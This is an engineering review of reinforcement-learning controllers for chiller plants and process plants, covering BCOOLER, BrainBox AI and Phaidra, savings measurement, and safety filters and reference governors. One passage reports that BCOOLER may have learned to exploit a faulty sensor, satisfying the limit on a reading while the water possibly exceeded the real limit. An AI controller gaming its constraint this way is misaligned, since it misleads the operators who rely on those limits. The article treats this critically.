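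Most of the possible savings come from dividing the work well between machines. Making the condenser water colder takes more tower fan power but reduces the chiller's power. In a hypothetical example, raising fan power from 30 to 50 kilowatts cuts the chiller's power from 400 to 360, a net saving of 20 kilowatts. Raising fan power to 90 kilowatts cuts the chiller's power only to 340, which eliminates the saving. The best balance and the best number of chillers to run both depend on the weather and the load. In mild weather at one of the sites, two chillers used more power than one at a load of 200 tons, but less than one at 800 tons.

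Most plants use a sequence of operations, a set of fixed rules that switches machines on and off and supplies the setpoints. Engineers write the rules from experience and keep them simple. In the conditions that Luo and colleagues plotted, Trane's rules held the condenser-water setpoint constant, while the learned controller usually chose a lower setpoint and the plant used less power.

### Twelve values every five minutes

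Every five minutes, the team's controller, BCOOLER, reads 50 measurements and sends 12 values to the building management system, which would otherwise take them from the fixed rules. Ordinary control loops then hold the setpoints. The permitted ranges at one site were as follows.

| What BCOOLER sets | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Chilled-water temperature, separately for three chillers | 40–52°F (4.4–11.1°C) |
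| Chilled-water temperature in free cooling | 42–52°F (5.6–11.1°C) |
| Cooling-tower water temperature | 40–100°F (4.4–37.8°C) |
| Condenser-water flow | 700–5,400 gallons a minute (about 160–1,230 cubic metres an hour) |
| Pressure difference that drives the chilled water | 12.5–20 psi (86–138 kilopascals) |
| Chillers running, with compressors and in free cooling | 0–3 of each |
| Cooling towers, condenser-water pumps and chilled-water pumps running | 1–3 of each |

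The highest flow in these ranges is nearly eight times the lowest, and a flow that suits three chillers could be wrong for one. BCOOLER therefore had 59 constraints on its actions, some based on values the facility manager chose, and another 24 on measurements such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant.

BCOOLER chooses its own actions, so it enforces the constraints on them exactly. It builds combinations of settings one value at a time and drops a partial combination as soon as it breaks a rule. This leaves up to 100,000 candidates, mostly close to the current settings. All of them are permitted, so the later steps can't select a forbidden action.

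The constraints on measurements depend on how the plant responds, which BCOOLER has to predict. Ten neural networks, which start training from different random weights, estimate energy use and the highest or lowest value that each restricted measurement will reach in the next 15 minutes. If $\mu$ is their average prediction, $\sigma$ the standard deviation among them and $u$ an upper limit, a candidate stays on the list only if

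$$\mu + \sigma \le u.$$

Suppose the water leaving the plant must be no warmer than 45°F. An action with an average prediction of 44.6°F and a standard deviation of 0.3°F passes, because the two add up to 44.9°F. Another action has a lower average, 44.4°F, but the networks disagree more about it. Its standard deviation of 0.8°F brings the total to 45.2°F, so BCOOLER drops it.

BCOOLER usually picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, it explores instead, choosing at random but favouring actions that look promising but uncertain, so that the networks can learn from the result. Exploratory actions have also passed both checks.

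The check on predictions leaves a thin margin. Even if $\sigma$ described the error accurately and the errors were normally distributed, an action that only just passed would break the limit 16% of the time. The search is likely to pick such actions because warmer chilled water saves chiller power, so the candidate that uses the least power is often the one closest to the limit. Ten networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction. Luo and colleagues claim only that BCOOLER respects these limits if its predictions are correct. The sites could tolerate a small amount of violation.

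Some decisions also require looking more than 15 minutes ahead. To protect the chillers, one constraint allowed them to switch on and off no more than once every two hours, so the controller should stop a chiller only if the others can carry the load for that long. The engineers wrote fixed rules for this decision. They left the chillers' rotation order out of the trial because it changes only every few weeks.

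The core method resembles that of Google's data-centre program. Luo and colleagues call BCOOLER reinforcement learning because its networks retrain every day on the results of its own decisions, and it uses the new estimates to make the next day's choices. The label seems fair, although the 15-minute horizon allows little long-term planning, and BCOOLER used hand-written rules for the decision that most needed such planning.

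### Handing the plant back

Trane's rules ran each plant by default. BCOOLER could send values at any time, but the building management system used them only after an operator flipped a switch. The management system also ran its own safety checks and could change a value before passing it to the equipment.

Control returned to the fixed rules automatically if BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or if it produced no action because of a bug or contradictory constraints. Trane's staff or the DeepMind and Google team could also stop BCOOLER by hand if its choices made them uncomfortable. Trane then had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

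This fallback was in better working order than most because the trial alternated the two controllers daily. Trane's rules ran the whole plant every other day, so people would soon have noticed a failure. At Yokkaichi, by contrast, the fallback is manual control, which operators now seldom practise. Luo and colleagues do not report how often BCOOLER lost control of the plant, or for which reasons.

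### Savings of 9% and 13%

Each trial lasted three months. The controllers alternated daily, so both faced similar weather and each ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The team discarded the first two hours after each switch, grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group.

BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's rules at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex. Luo and colleagues report that it met the constraints on measurements most of the time, about as often as Trane's rules did. Engineers had tuned those rules while preparing the sites for the trial, so the baseline was probably better than an average plant's.

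The team published no confidence intervals. The controllers alternated for three months, so each ran for about 45 days. If daily energy use still varied randomly by 10% after the corrections for weather and load, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 4 percentage points, and the 9% saving could be between 5% and 13%. With random variation of 20%, the margin would be about 8 points, and the range of 1% to 17% would barely exclude zero.

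A two-hour gap is short for a building, because walls and floors can store heat for days. If BCOOLER left the rooms slightly warm, the chillers would have to remove extra heat the next day under Trane's rules. The comparison within load groups should correct for most of this, because it measures the power needed to deliver the same amount of cooling. The reported savings cover only the chiller plant, not the fans inside the buildings, which may have to blow more air when the chilled water is warmer.

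BCOOLER's savings also varied with the season and were largest in cool weather and at low loads. On hot days the machines ran near capacity, which left the controller fewer options. At one site, where the trial ran from July to the start of November 2021, the cumulative saving rose over time. Luo and colleagues suggest that it rose because the networks had more data, because engineers fixed software faults during the trial, or because autumn gave the controller more options. Only the first explanation would mean that learning improved the controller. A trial through a hot summer might well have produced a smaller saving.

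### Why the trial took so much work

The team had no simulator and, as at Big West, many settings had hardly changed in the records. The networks could therefore predict energy use quite well without using the settings. Ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal this. The engineers found it by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what they knew about chillers. They collected dozens of these relationships and used a new model's combined score on them to decide whether to deploy it.

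To fix the problem, they gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the older dataset was about ten times as large. This data covered more varied settings. But the plant produced only about 300 new examples a day, and the facility managers expected the controller to perform as well as the fixed rules within a few weeks.

Writing down the constraints was also slow. Facility managers can easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never needed to define every one mathematically. Some of their constraints contradicted one another. Others prevented BCOOLER from taking actions that were routine under Trane's rules, and the team relaxed these with Trane's agreement. Relaxing a constraint this way is harmless enough when it only keeps people comfortable, but would need an independent check in a plant where the limit prevents an accident.

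In one discovery that Luo and colleagues present as a success, BCOOLER may have learned to exploit a faulty sensor. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor's reading to exactly 45°F. This was a useful correction if the chiller's sensor was wrong. But if the main sensor was reading low, the water was actually at 47°F, above the limit. BCOOLER could not distinguish the two cases because the constraint applied to the reading, not the water's actual temperature.

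Equipment and sensors also changed during the trials. Chillers lose capacity as their surfaces foul and regain it immediately after cleaning. Because of these changes, the team couldn't run the controller with and without each improvement for long enough to compare the results, so nobody knows which improvements made a difference.

### BrainBox AI: automated control without a clear case of RL

Trane sells a different AI controller. In September 2023 its parent company, Trane Technologies, launched a service that runs on software from BrainBox AI, a Montreal company (Trane Technologies, 2023). Trane Technologies completed its purchase of BrainBox AI on 3 January 2025 (Trane Technologies, 2025). When it announced the deal, Trane Technologies said the software was in more than 14,000 commercial buildings.

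In *Lifting the veil on BrainBox AI's data architecture*, a company interview, control and safety manager Calado Varela says the software sends commands for equipment such as boilers, chillers, fans and dampers, every minute on the water side and every five minutes on the air side. One of his early algorithms chose start and stop times, and might turn the heating on 15 minutes before people arrive instead of two hours before.

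An automatic checker called the Guardian and a set of rules based on standards from ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, both examine the commands and the state of the building. If they find a problem that the software can't solve, the software releases the equipment to the building's own controls. BrainBox AI's staff monitor the buildings around the clock in case this fails. Calado Varela gives the example of a building that cools to 10°C at night because everything is off. The software raises an alert and releases the equipment, the building's own controls heat the building, and the software takes over again. Many buildings' own night settings would start the heating well before the temperature fell to 10°C, so the example also suggests how long an "off" command could override them. He gives no numerical limits for setpoints.

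The override depends on BACnet, a common communication standard for building equipment. Each point that a program can command, such as a fan's on/off switch, has 16 numbered slots, and the equipment follows the filled slot with the lowest number. BrainBox AI typically writes to slot 9. A technician can keep a fan off by writing "off" to slot 8, which overrides BrainBox AI until the technician clears that slot. When BrainBox AI clears slot 9, control returns to the building's ordinary program, which uses a higher-numbered slot.

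This is a simple and robust way to give staff priority, because the building's own equipment enforces it. But a value in a slot normally stays there until something clears it. If the internet connection failed while slot 9 contained "off", a device on site would have to detect the failure and clear the slot. Calado Varela doesn't discuss that case.

Tenants and shoppers have less control than technicians. The interview doesn't mention thermostats that occupants can adjust, and in a building without them, someone who is too cold can only complain. Building managers call these complaints "hot and cold calls", and BrainBox AI advertises fewer of them on its product page, *AI Control*.

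There is little sign of RL in the product. BrainBox AI and Trane describe deep learning that predicts what a building will need, combined with algorithms that act on the predictions. Trane Technologies lists research on predicting indoor temperatures, estimating occupancy and related subjects on its AI laboratory's page. The only title there that includes RL is about predicting occupants' preferred thermostat settings. BrainBox AI might use RL without advertising it, but this evidence doesn't justify counting its 14,000 buildings as RL deployments.

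The savings claims are also weak. Trane (2023) advertises a reduction of "up to 25%" in heating and cooling costs in a sales sheet that cites an article by BrainBox AI. In the 2025 announcement, the same 25% applies to energy consumption. Reductions in cost and consumption can differ considerably where electricity prices vary by the hour. "Up to" also gives only the best result, so the typical saving is unknown.

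### Phaidra at a vaccine plant

Phaidra says it uses RL to control chiller plants, which it also uses in its liquid cooling for AI servers. Its slide deck *Prepare your DE Systems for AI Integration* (2023) lists the number of chillers, pumps and cooling towers running and the chillers' setpoints among the controller's adjustments. BCOOLER controls much the same things. Phaidra hasn't published its algorithm in as much detail as BCOOLER's, so its claim to use RL is specific but hard to check.

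According to Phaidra's *Virtual Plant Operator Technology* (2024), the controller works within a range for each setpoint and within temperature and pressure limits tighter than the customer's own. Control returns to the local system if a sensor drifts, the connection drops, the constraints are misconfigured or the system detects a cyberattack. Operators also have a manual kill switch. As operators become more comfortable with the controller, the limits can move closer to the equipment's real limits.

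Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024) describes an AI control system at Merck's site in West Point, Pennsylvania, where four connected chiller plants serve the production of vaccines and other medicines. For a month in spring 2021, one plant ran in advisory mode. When staff rejected a recommendation, they explained why, which gave Phaidra a record of their reasons. Such a record is missing for Yokkaichi and DeepThermal. Phaidra reports energy savings of 16.2% compared with the plant's fixed rules, and temperatures that were 70.5% more stable.

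By the end of 2022, separate agents were running all four plants autonomously an average of 84% of the time. Phaidra says that operators can take over when they need to work on equipment, but does not break down the other 16%. The 2023 slides nevertheless advertise the product with the words "No oversight required".

Phaidra admits that the improvements under autonomous control were smaller than in the advisory month, but doesn't give the later percentage. It attributes the difference to a lack of coordination between the four plants, which feed the same pipe network, and in early 2023 it added a fifth agent to divide the load among them. This explanation is plausible, and the case is a rare public example of a problem that could also arise with several agents at a gas plant like Fadhili. But staff had also been removing bad recommendations during the advisory month, and a result from one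 spring month may not last through a year. Phaidra's explanation would be more convincing if the savings had returned to 16% once the fifth agent started, but the company reports only that the trends continued to improve.

### What field tests in buildings usually show

*Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers that report 206 tests in real buildings. Most used MPC. Only 11 of the papers on commercial buildings covered RL, and they report 20 tests. All the RL studies trained the policy in a simulator first, and they typically handled comfort and equipment limits through penalties in the reward, which are less strict than BCOOLER's exact filter on actions.

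Of the commercial tests with a known length, 46% lasted less than a week and 27% lasted a month or more. Just under a third compared the new controller with a simulation of the old one instead of with measurements, and 71% controlled only part of a building. Khabbazi and colleagues find that short tests, simulated baselines and partial control all tend to go with larger reported savings.

The errors in a simulated baseline are often as large as the 10% to 20% saving researchers want to detect. Researchers also tune the simulation by hand and may unintentionally favour their own controller. A short test can overstate the saving, because the new controller can let a building cool for a few days and the energy needed to rewarm the walls is used only after the next controller takes over.

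Controlling part of a building causes a subtler error, which Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, work out exactly. Take a heated room that loses 45 watts to the outdoors for each degree of temperature difference, and exchanges 90 watts per degree with the rest of the building. If a new controller keeps the room 1°C cooler, the room's own heating falls by 135 watts. But 90 of those watts now flow in through the inside walls, and the neighbouring rooms' heaters have to supply them. The real saving is 45 watts, a third of what the room's meter shows. If $\alpha_{in}$ and $\alpha_{out}$ are the two rates of heat flow and energy prices change slowly,

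$$\frac{\text{overestimate}}{\text{true saving}} = \frac{\alpha_{in}}{\alpha_{out}}.$$

For a room with no outside walls, $\alpha_{out}$ is zero and none of the apparent saving is real. In their simulation of a five-day cold spell, the controlled room's heating bill fell by 18%, from $10.17 to $8.34, but the rest of the building's rose by $1.21, so the building as a whole saved $0.62, or 1.5%. Of the 80 commercial papers in the earlier review, 46 controlled less than a whole building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for this heat flow when reporting savings.

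In commercial field tests, reported energy savings averaged 27% for tests of part of a building and 13% for tests of whole buildings, weighted by test length. Khabbazi and colleagues then excluded tests with weak baselines, small controlled areas or short durations. The remaining 28 commercial tests had weighted average savings of 15% for energy and 13% for cost. These averages combine MPC and RL, so they aren't evidence that RL is the better method. They may also be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish failed trials.

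BCOOLER's savings of 9% and 13% look more believable because they are ordinary compared with that average. Its lack of confidence intervals is also common, since only 9% of the papers gave any. Only 13 of the 104 papers discussed the cost of installing and running the controller. That cost could determine whether an owner adopts one, given how much expert time BCOOLER needed at each site.

### What a mistake costs in a building

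A bad setpoint in an office or shop usually makes people uncomfortable, wastes electricity or wears out a machine by starting it too often. Buildings also respond slowly, so somebody will probably notice and complain before anything worse happens. A room at 20°C whose heating fails on a freezing day cools by about 2.6°C in the first hour, calculated from the figures in Khabbazi and Kircher's example and ignoring heat from people and the sun. Chillers and boilers also normally have built-in protection that shuts them down on low water flow or dangerous temperatures, whatever the setpoint. If applied to buildings, Japan's plant-safety guideline would probably put an overheated office in its lowest grade of severity.

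A building owner can therefore reasonably accept risks that the owner of a gas-treatment unit should refuse. BCOOLER made about 14 deliberately experimental decisions a day on working equipment, and its limits on measurements could be violated about as often as they were under the old rules. That standard is sensible for the temperature of a shopping centre, because the old rules were already acceptable and a violation does little harm. A single violation of a hydrogen sulphide limit could kill someone, so matching the old controller's average violation rate would not be enough.

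A fault in a cloud service can affect thousands of buildings on the same day, even if the result in each is only a cold morning. Calado Varela says BrainBox AI can connect hundreds of new buildings a day because it has automated most of the work. At that pace, nobody can examine each building's constraints as closely as Trane and the facility managers did for BCOOLER, so the automatic release to local controls has to work with little human attention.

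Some buildings also contain people or goods that need more protection. Frozen pipes can flood a building, poor ventilation can spread infection in a hospital, and fans that clear smoke may have to run in a fire. BACnet reserves its first two slots for life safety, so a program that writes to slot 9 can't override a smoke-control command if the installers have used the slots correctly. At Merck, temperatures were out of bounds just under 3% of the time before Phaidra arrived, or up to 11 days a year, and a long enough excursion might spoil medicines. The mixed-use complex in the DeepMind trial had a clinic, but Luo and colleagues don't say whether its rooms had stricter limits than the shops.

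## What limits on a controller's output guarantee

Most of the owners described so far restrict the values the learned controller may output, as with the rule-based limits at Yokkaichi and the 59 constraints on BCOOLER's actions. Such limits are easy to test, but they affect what an owner mainly cares about, such as the level in a tank or the pressure in a pipe, only through the plant's response.

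### Clamps, rate limits and penalties

The simplest limit is a clamp, which keeps a setting between $u_{min}$ and $u_{max}$, as Google did with its random fan and valve settings. With a range of 20% to 60%, a request to open a valve to 75% becomes 60%. A rate limit restricts the change from one step to the next, $|u_t - u_{t-1}| \le \Delta$. If $\Delta$ is 2 percentage points, a valve at 40% needs at least ten steps to reach 60%.

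Developers can also build the range into the neural network. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes power-system controllers that use a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to keep outputs within their permitted intervals. Unlike a clamp in the DCS, which enforces the same range, this limit disappears if someone installs a different network.

A more flexible limit depends on the state of the plant. Bloor and colleagues write it as $u_t \in \mathbb{U}(x_t)$, where $u_t$ is the controller's action, $x_t$ is the state, and $\mathbb{U}(x_t)$ is the set of actions permitted in that state. For example, a heater might be allowed full power below 70°C but only half power above it.

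A penalty in the reward does not limit a controller's output, because it does not block any action. In its table of control methods, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees of model-free RL, the family that includes FKDPP, as "none intrinsic".

### When fixed limits are enough

Fixed limits guarantee safety if every permitted action keeps the plant safe from every state it can get into. More exactly, there must be a set $\mathcal{S}$ of safe states such that

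$$f(x,u,w) \in \mathcal{S} \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{S},\ u \in \mathcal{U},\ w \in \mathcal{W}.$$

Here $f$ gives the next state, $\mathcal{U}$ contains the permitted actions and $\mathcal{W}$ contains the disturbances that the engineers expect. If the plant starts in $\mathcal{S}$, no policy can take it out of $\mathcal{S}$, however badly trained. This guarantee depends on the lower control loops working, because they are part of $f$. If there is a rate limit, the state includes the previous action.

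An electric water heater can meet this condition. Suppose 2 cubic metres of water an hour enter at 20°C, and the policy may set the power anywhere from 0 to 100 kilowatts. At full power the water settles at about 63°C, and no pattern of settings can make it hotter. The clamp therefore guarantees that maximum without anyone examining the policy. If the flow drops to 1 cubic metre an hour, however, the same 100 kilowatts would be enough to boil the water, so the guarantee covers only the flows that the engineers allowed for.

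The heater is an easy case because hotter water carries away more heat, which stops the temperature from rising further. Many vessels in a plant do not balance themselves this way.

### A tank that overflows within its limits

Take a tank with a floor area of 4 square metres and a height of 2.5 metres, filled to 1.5 metres. A policy sets both the inflow and the outflow, each from 8 to 12 cubic metres an hour, and there is no level loop underneath. If it chooses 12 in and 8 out, both values are legal, and

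$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{12-8}{4} = 1 \text{ metre per hour}.$$

The tank overflows in one hour. With 8 in and 12 out, it runs dry in an hour and a half.

A rate limit delays the overflow only slightly. If both flows start at 10 cubic metres an hour and each may change by 0.5 every five minutes, the tank overflows after about 68 minutes instead of 60. The rate limit can also do harm by slowing the recovery. If the policy begins to correct the flows when the level is at 2.4 metres, the level rises another 12.5 centimetres before the flows are equal, and the tank still overflows.

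Narrower ranges only delay overflowing or running dry. With both flows between 9.5 and 10.5, overflow happens after four hours. To rule out both failures, engineers would have to shrink the two ranges to a single shared value, which would leave the policy nothing to control.

### A limit that depends on the level

The danger lies in the difference between the flows, so the limit has to apply to both together. A joint limit of 1 cubic metre an hour on the difference would still let the tank overflow after four hours. The permitted difference has to shrink as the tank fills. With a ceiling of 2.3 metres, a suitable rule is

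$$q_{in} - q_{out} \le 4\,(2.3 - h).$$

| Level | Largest permitted surplus of inflow (cubic metres an hour) |
|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 3.2 |
| 1.8 m | 2.0 |
| 2.0 m | 1.2 |
| 2.2 m | 0.4 |
| 2.3 m | 0 |

If the logic applies this rule every five minutes, the level can rise by at most a twelfth of the remaining distance to the ceiling in each step, so it never reaches the ceiling. A matching rule for the outflow keeps the tank from running dry. Equal inflow and outflow always satisfy both rules, so the policy always has a permitted action.

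If the policy outputs an inflow of 12 and an outflow of 8 at a level of 2.0 metres, the logic can apply the nearest permitted pair, an inflow of 10.6 and an outflow of 9.4. To do this, it has to receive both values, even if they come from different agents.

The rule is a simple example of a control barrier function. Schoellig and colleagues define one through a quantity $b(x)$ that is zero or more in the safe set, and require

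$$b(x_{k+1}) - b(x_k) \ge -\alpha\big(b(x_k)\big),$$

where the function $\alpha$ sets how much of the remaining margin one step may use. For the tank, $b$ is $2.3 - h$ and $\alpha$ takes a twelfth of it.

An inflow limit calculated from the requested flows keeps the tank level below its ceiling only if the valves deliver those flows. Suppose the policy requests an inflow and an outflow of 12 cubic metres an hour, but the outlet valve sticks at 8. The limit allows the inflow because the requested flows balance, yet the level rises by a metre an hour. Using the measured outflow solves this, since the permitted inflow then falls to 8 as the level reaches the ceiling. But if the outflow drops to 6, even the smallest permitted inflow is too much, and something other than the limit has to stop the feed.

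Engineers can design some limits to allow for equipment failure. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) simulates a polymerisation reactor whose reaction gives off a lot of heat. One limit restricts the highest temperature the reactor could reach if all cooling failed. For example, a reactor at 80°C might hold enough unreacted material to heat itself to 110°C without cooling. If the limit on this worst-case temperature were 105°C, the controller would have to feed material more slowly even though the actual temperature was normal.

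### What a false level reading does

The level-dependent rule relies on a sensor. If the sensor sticks at 1.5 metres, the rule permits a surplus of 3.2 cubic metres an hour indefinitely, and the tank overflows after 75 minutes, compared with 60 minutes without the rule.

A constant sensor error is less serious. The ceiling is 20 centimetres below the brim, so the rule still prevents an overflow if the sensor reads up to 20 centimetres low. If it reads 30 centimetres low, an overflow can happen before the reading reaches the ceiling.

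Fixed clamps don't have this weakness, because they don't use the measurement. It makes sense to keep them as outer limits on a level-dependent rule, so that a false reading can't permit flows outside the original range.

A volume balance can reveal the stuck sensor. With a surplus of 3.2 cubic metres an hour, the level should rise by 20 centimetres in 15 minutes, so a reading that hasn't moved is evidently wrong. *Liquid Handling of the JUNO Experiment* (2025) describes a check of this kind, used while filling the JUNO neutrino detector in China. The team calculated the position of the boundary between two liquids from the volumes pumped in and drained, and continuously compared it with four level gauges and separate float gauges.

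A tank level calculated from inflow and outflow drifts over time. If the flow meters are each wrong by 0.12 cubic metres an hour (1% of full flow) in opposite directions, the calculated level can be wrong by 20 centimetres after little more than three hours. The calculation is good for detecting a sudden failure but can't replace the level sensor for a whole day.

### Oscillation within the limits

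A policy can also cause trouble without moving the plant towards a dangerous state. Suppose the tank's rate limit is looser, at 2 cubic metres an hour every five minutes. The policy can then swing each flow from 8 to 12 cubic metres an hour and back every 20 minutes, or 72 times a day. If the two flows move together, the level stays constant and every limit holds, but the valves wear and the feed to the next unit varies by 20% either side of its average.

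Engineers can smooth a controller's output to prevent this. According to *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025), such smoothing is common in industry and makes valves and other actuators last longer. However, smoothing adds delay, which can itself make a feedback loop oscillate. An alternative is to limit the output's total movement over a longer period, for example to 10 cubic metres per hour of change within any 60 minutes. The policy could then make one large, fast correction but couldn't keep repeating it. Emergencies would need an exception.

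### The cost of limits that are too tight

The most profitable operating point is often at the edge of what is allowed, so tight limits cost money. They can also prevent equipment from doing its job. Many tanks, for example, exist to absorb differences in flow between the units before and after them. If the policy has to keep inflow and outflow within 1% of each other, the tank can't absorb these differences, and an upstream disturbance passes straight through.

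Tight limits can make an accident more likely. If the outlet valve can pass 16 cubic metres an hour but the limit is 12, the policy can't use the extra capacity when inflow surges to 15. An engineer who sets the limit based on normal operation may not have considered such a surge.

A safety limit can be poorly matched to the process it constrains. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) put a safety check between a language model, which chose purity targets every five minutes, and the ordinary controls of a simulated distillation column. The check intervened 590 times in one set of 250 runs. In 534 of those cases, the product specification lay exactly on a safety limit, which left no room for error even when the column was running normally. At one stage the check rejected normal operation because of rounding errors of about one part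 in 100 million, and Rosenthal had to add a small tolerance.

Rosenthal also counts 318 harmful proposals that the check corrected, so the two groups must overlap if they come from the same runs. The check was useful, but an operator who saw hundreds of interventions caused by an awkwardly placed limit might well start ignoring them.

### Safety filters

A safety filter works like the digital-twin check for data centres: it predicts what an action will lead to and changes the action only if necessary. The predictive form, which Schoellig and colleagues set out in full, solves the following problem at every step:

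$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}}\quad & \lVert u_0 - u_{des}\rVert^2\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_0 = x_{now},\\
& x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \quad i = 0,\dots,T-1,\\
& g(x_i,u_i) \le 0, \quad i = 0,\dots,T-1,\\
& x_T \in \mathcal{S}_f.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $u_{des}$ is the action the policy proposes, and the program searches for a $T$-step plan whose first action is as close to it as possible. The plan must start from the present state, follow the model $f$, satisfy the limits $g$ at every step, and end in $\mathcal{S}_f$, a set of states from which a known, simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. The filter applies only the first action and then solves the problem again with new measurements.

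If the model is right, the condition on the final state ensures that a safe plan always exists once the first one does. At each step, the rest of the old plan is still available, and the simple controller can extend it by one action. BCOOLER's check on the next 15 minutes has no such condition, so an action can pass the check and still lead to a state from which no safe plan exists.

On the tank, the simple controller could hold the two flows equal, and $\mathcal{S}_f$ could contain every state with equal flows and a level of at most 2.3 metres. Assume again that each flow may change by up to 0.5 cubic metres an hour every five minutes. The level is 2.05 metres, and the policy outputs flows of 12 in and 8 out, the same as now. The filter calculates that after one more step at these flows, it could still make them equal by the time the level reaches 2.26 metres, so it allows the action. Five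 minutes later the level is 2.13 metres. Another step at the same flows would now take the level past 2.3 metres before the flows could be made equal, so the filter changes them to 11.75 in and 8.25 out, the smallest change that leaves a safe plan.

At 2.05 metres, the level-dependent rule would have permitted a surplus of only 1 cubic metre an hour, compared with 4 under the filter. The filter's prediction lets the policy use more of the tank, but it requires a model and an optimisation program instead of one line of arithmetic.

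The guarantee holds only if the state is known, a safe plan exists at the start, and the simple controller works when it is needed. The model has to be exact, or the engineers have to know its maximum error and tighten the limits to allow for it. The computer also has to find the answer in time.

Some versions guarantee only a certain probability of respecting a limit at each step. With a step every five minutes, a probability of 99.9% still allows an average of 105 violations a year.

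Engineers could instead calculate the whole set of safe states beforehand, which would make the check during operation very quick. However, Schoellig and colleagues point out that the computation needed to do this on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid points per variable, a single tank level needs 100 values, while the 82 variables in Rosenthal's column would need $10^{164}$.

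Looking only one step ahead takes less computation, but *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026), which applies a filter to a construction vehicle, warns that filters that correct only the next action can be short-sighted, too cautious or prone to oscillation. Oscillation may occur when the policy keeps pushing towards a limit and the filter keeps correcting it.

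### Reference governors

A reference governor does a similar job for a controller that writes setpoints. A setpoint that is safe once the plant has settled there can still be dangerous on the way, as *Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems using Online Convex Optimization* (2026) notes. Suppose the tank has a level loop that overshoots by 25% of any change in its setpoint. A clamp on the setpoint treats a move from 1.5 to 2.3 metres the same as a move from 2.1 to 2.3, although the first takes the level up to 2.5, the brim, and the second only to 2.35.

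The governor moves the setpoint only part of the way. If $r_t$ is the setpoint the policy wants and $v_{t-1}$ the last one applied, the new one is

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + \kappa_t\,(r_t - v_{t-1}),$$

where $\kappa_t$ is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which the plant would stay within its limits if $v_t$ never changed again. In the example, with a maximum level of 2.4 metres, $\kappa$ is 0.9 and the first setpoint is 2.22 metres. As the level settles, the governor can apply the rest.

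A reference governor needs a working control loop beneath it. *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025) assumes that this loop is already stable and that the state measurements are accurate. A governor would therefore suit Big West's refinery, where APC and PID loops hold the targets, better than the two valves at Yokkaichi.

Ayubirad, Akbar and Ossareh (2025), in *Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems*, tested a governor on a simulated electrolyser, which uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen pressure had to stay between 2.5 and 4.5 bar, but large, sudden changes in power between 3 and 14 kilowatts pushed it out of that range because the gas left too slowly. A conventional smoothing filter prevented this only if it was slow enough for the largest possible change. Every tenth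 of a second, the governor checked 190 inequalities that the team had calculated in advance. It kept the pressure within range, and the electrolyser produced more hydrogen than it did with the filter.

### Simulated results on chemical processes

*A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports probably the most informative test of a predictive filter on a chemical process, because the test included disturbances and model errors. It simulated the continuous production of an antibody drug in which at least 35% of the product had to carry a certain sugar structure, and the most profitable share was exactly 35%.

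In the first comparison, an ordinary feedback controller had an average loss of 1.43, which combined penalties for violations and for straying from the optimum. Adding the filter reduced the loss to 1.06, but violations were still frequent because the filter couldn't predict future disturbances. A safety margin stopped the violations but moved production so far from the optimum that the loss rose to 1.28.

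The team then let the program adjust the margin by trial and error, and added random variations to the controller's output to imitate a learning controller that explores. The filter reduced the average loss by 60%, from 1.34 to 0.53. When the team made the disturbances 30% smaller, the program detected the change and learned a new margin.

Adjusting the margin by trial, though a good way to manage a cost, is poorly suited to preventing an accident because each adjustment required the program to try two margins for four hours each, and some of them allowed more violations.

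Rosenthal's check on the distillation column also uses prediction. It copies the state of the column into a second simulation, runs the proposed targets for 30 minutes and tests the result against nine constraints. If the result violates any of them, the check keeps the last accepted targets. At one operating point, this cut the worst accumulated purity error from 11.46 to 0.77. But the plant was a simulation and the check used an exact copy of it, so the test did not include model error. The check also assumed that the feed would not change during the next 30 minutes. If the feed has changed since the last targets were accepted, those targets may no longer be safe.

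Other groups are trying to make filters less intrusive or less dependent on a model. TU Dortmund's *New Publication in Computers & Chemical Engineering* describes work by Gerold and Lucia (2026) on shielding, in which a program simulates what would follow each proposed action and switches to a backup controller if it finds a violation. An adjustable safety parameter reduces unnecessary switching. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, train the filter by RL and report that it beat conventional predictive filters in numerical tests. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) adjusts a policy's actions to lower an estimated cost. This can improve the actions but doesn't guarantee that the plant stays within a limit.

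There appears to be no published case of a predictive filter with a proven safe final state protecting an RL policy on a full-scale chemical plant. Kummer's *Self-learning Agents in Process and Systems Engineering* presents policies trained to avoid runaway reactions, but leaves even a test on a laboratory pilot plant to future work.

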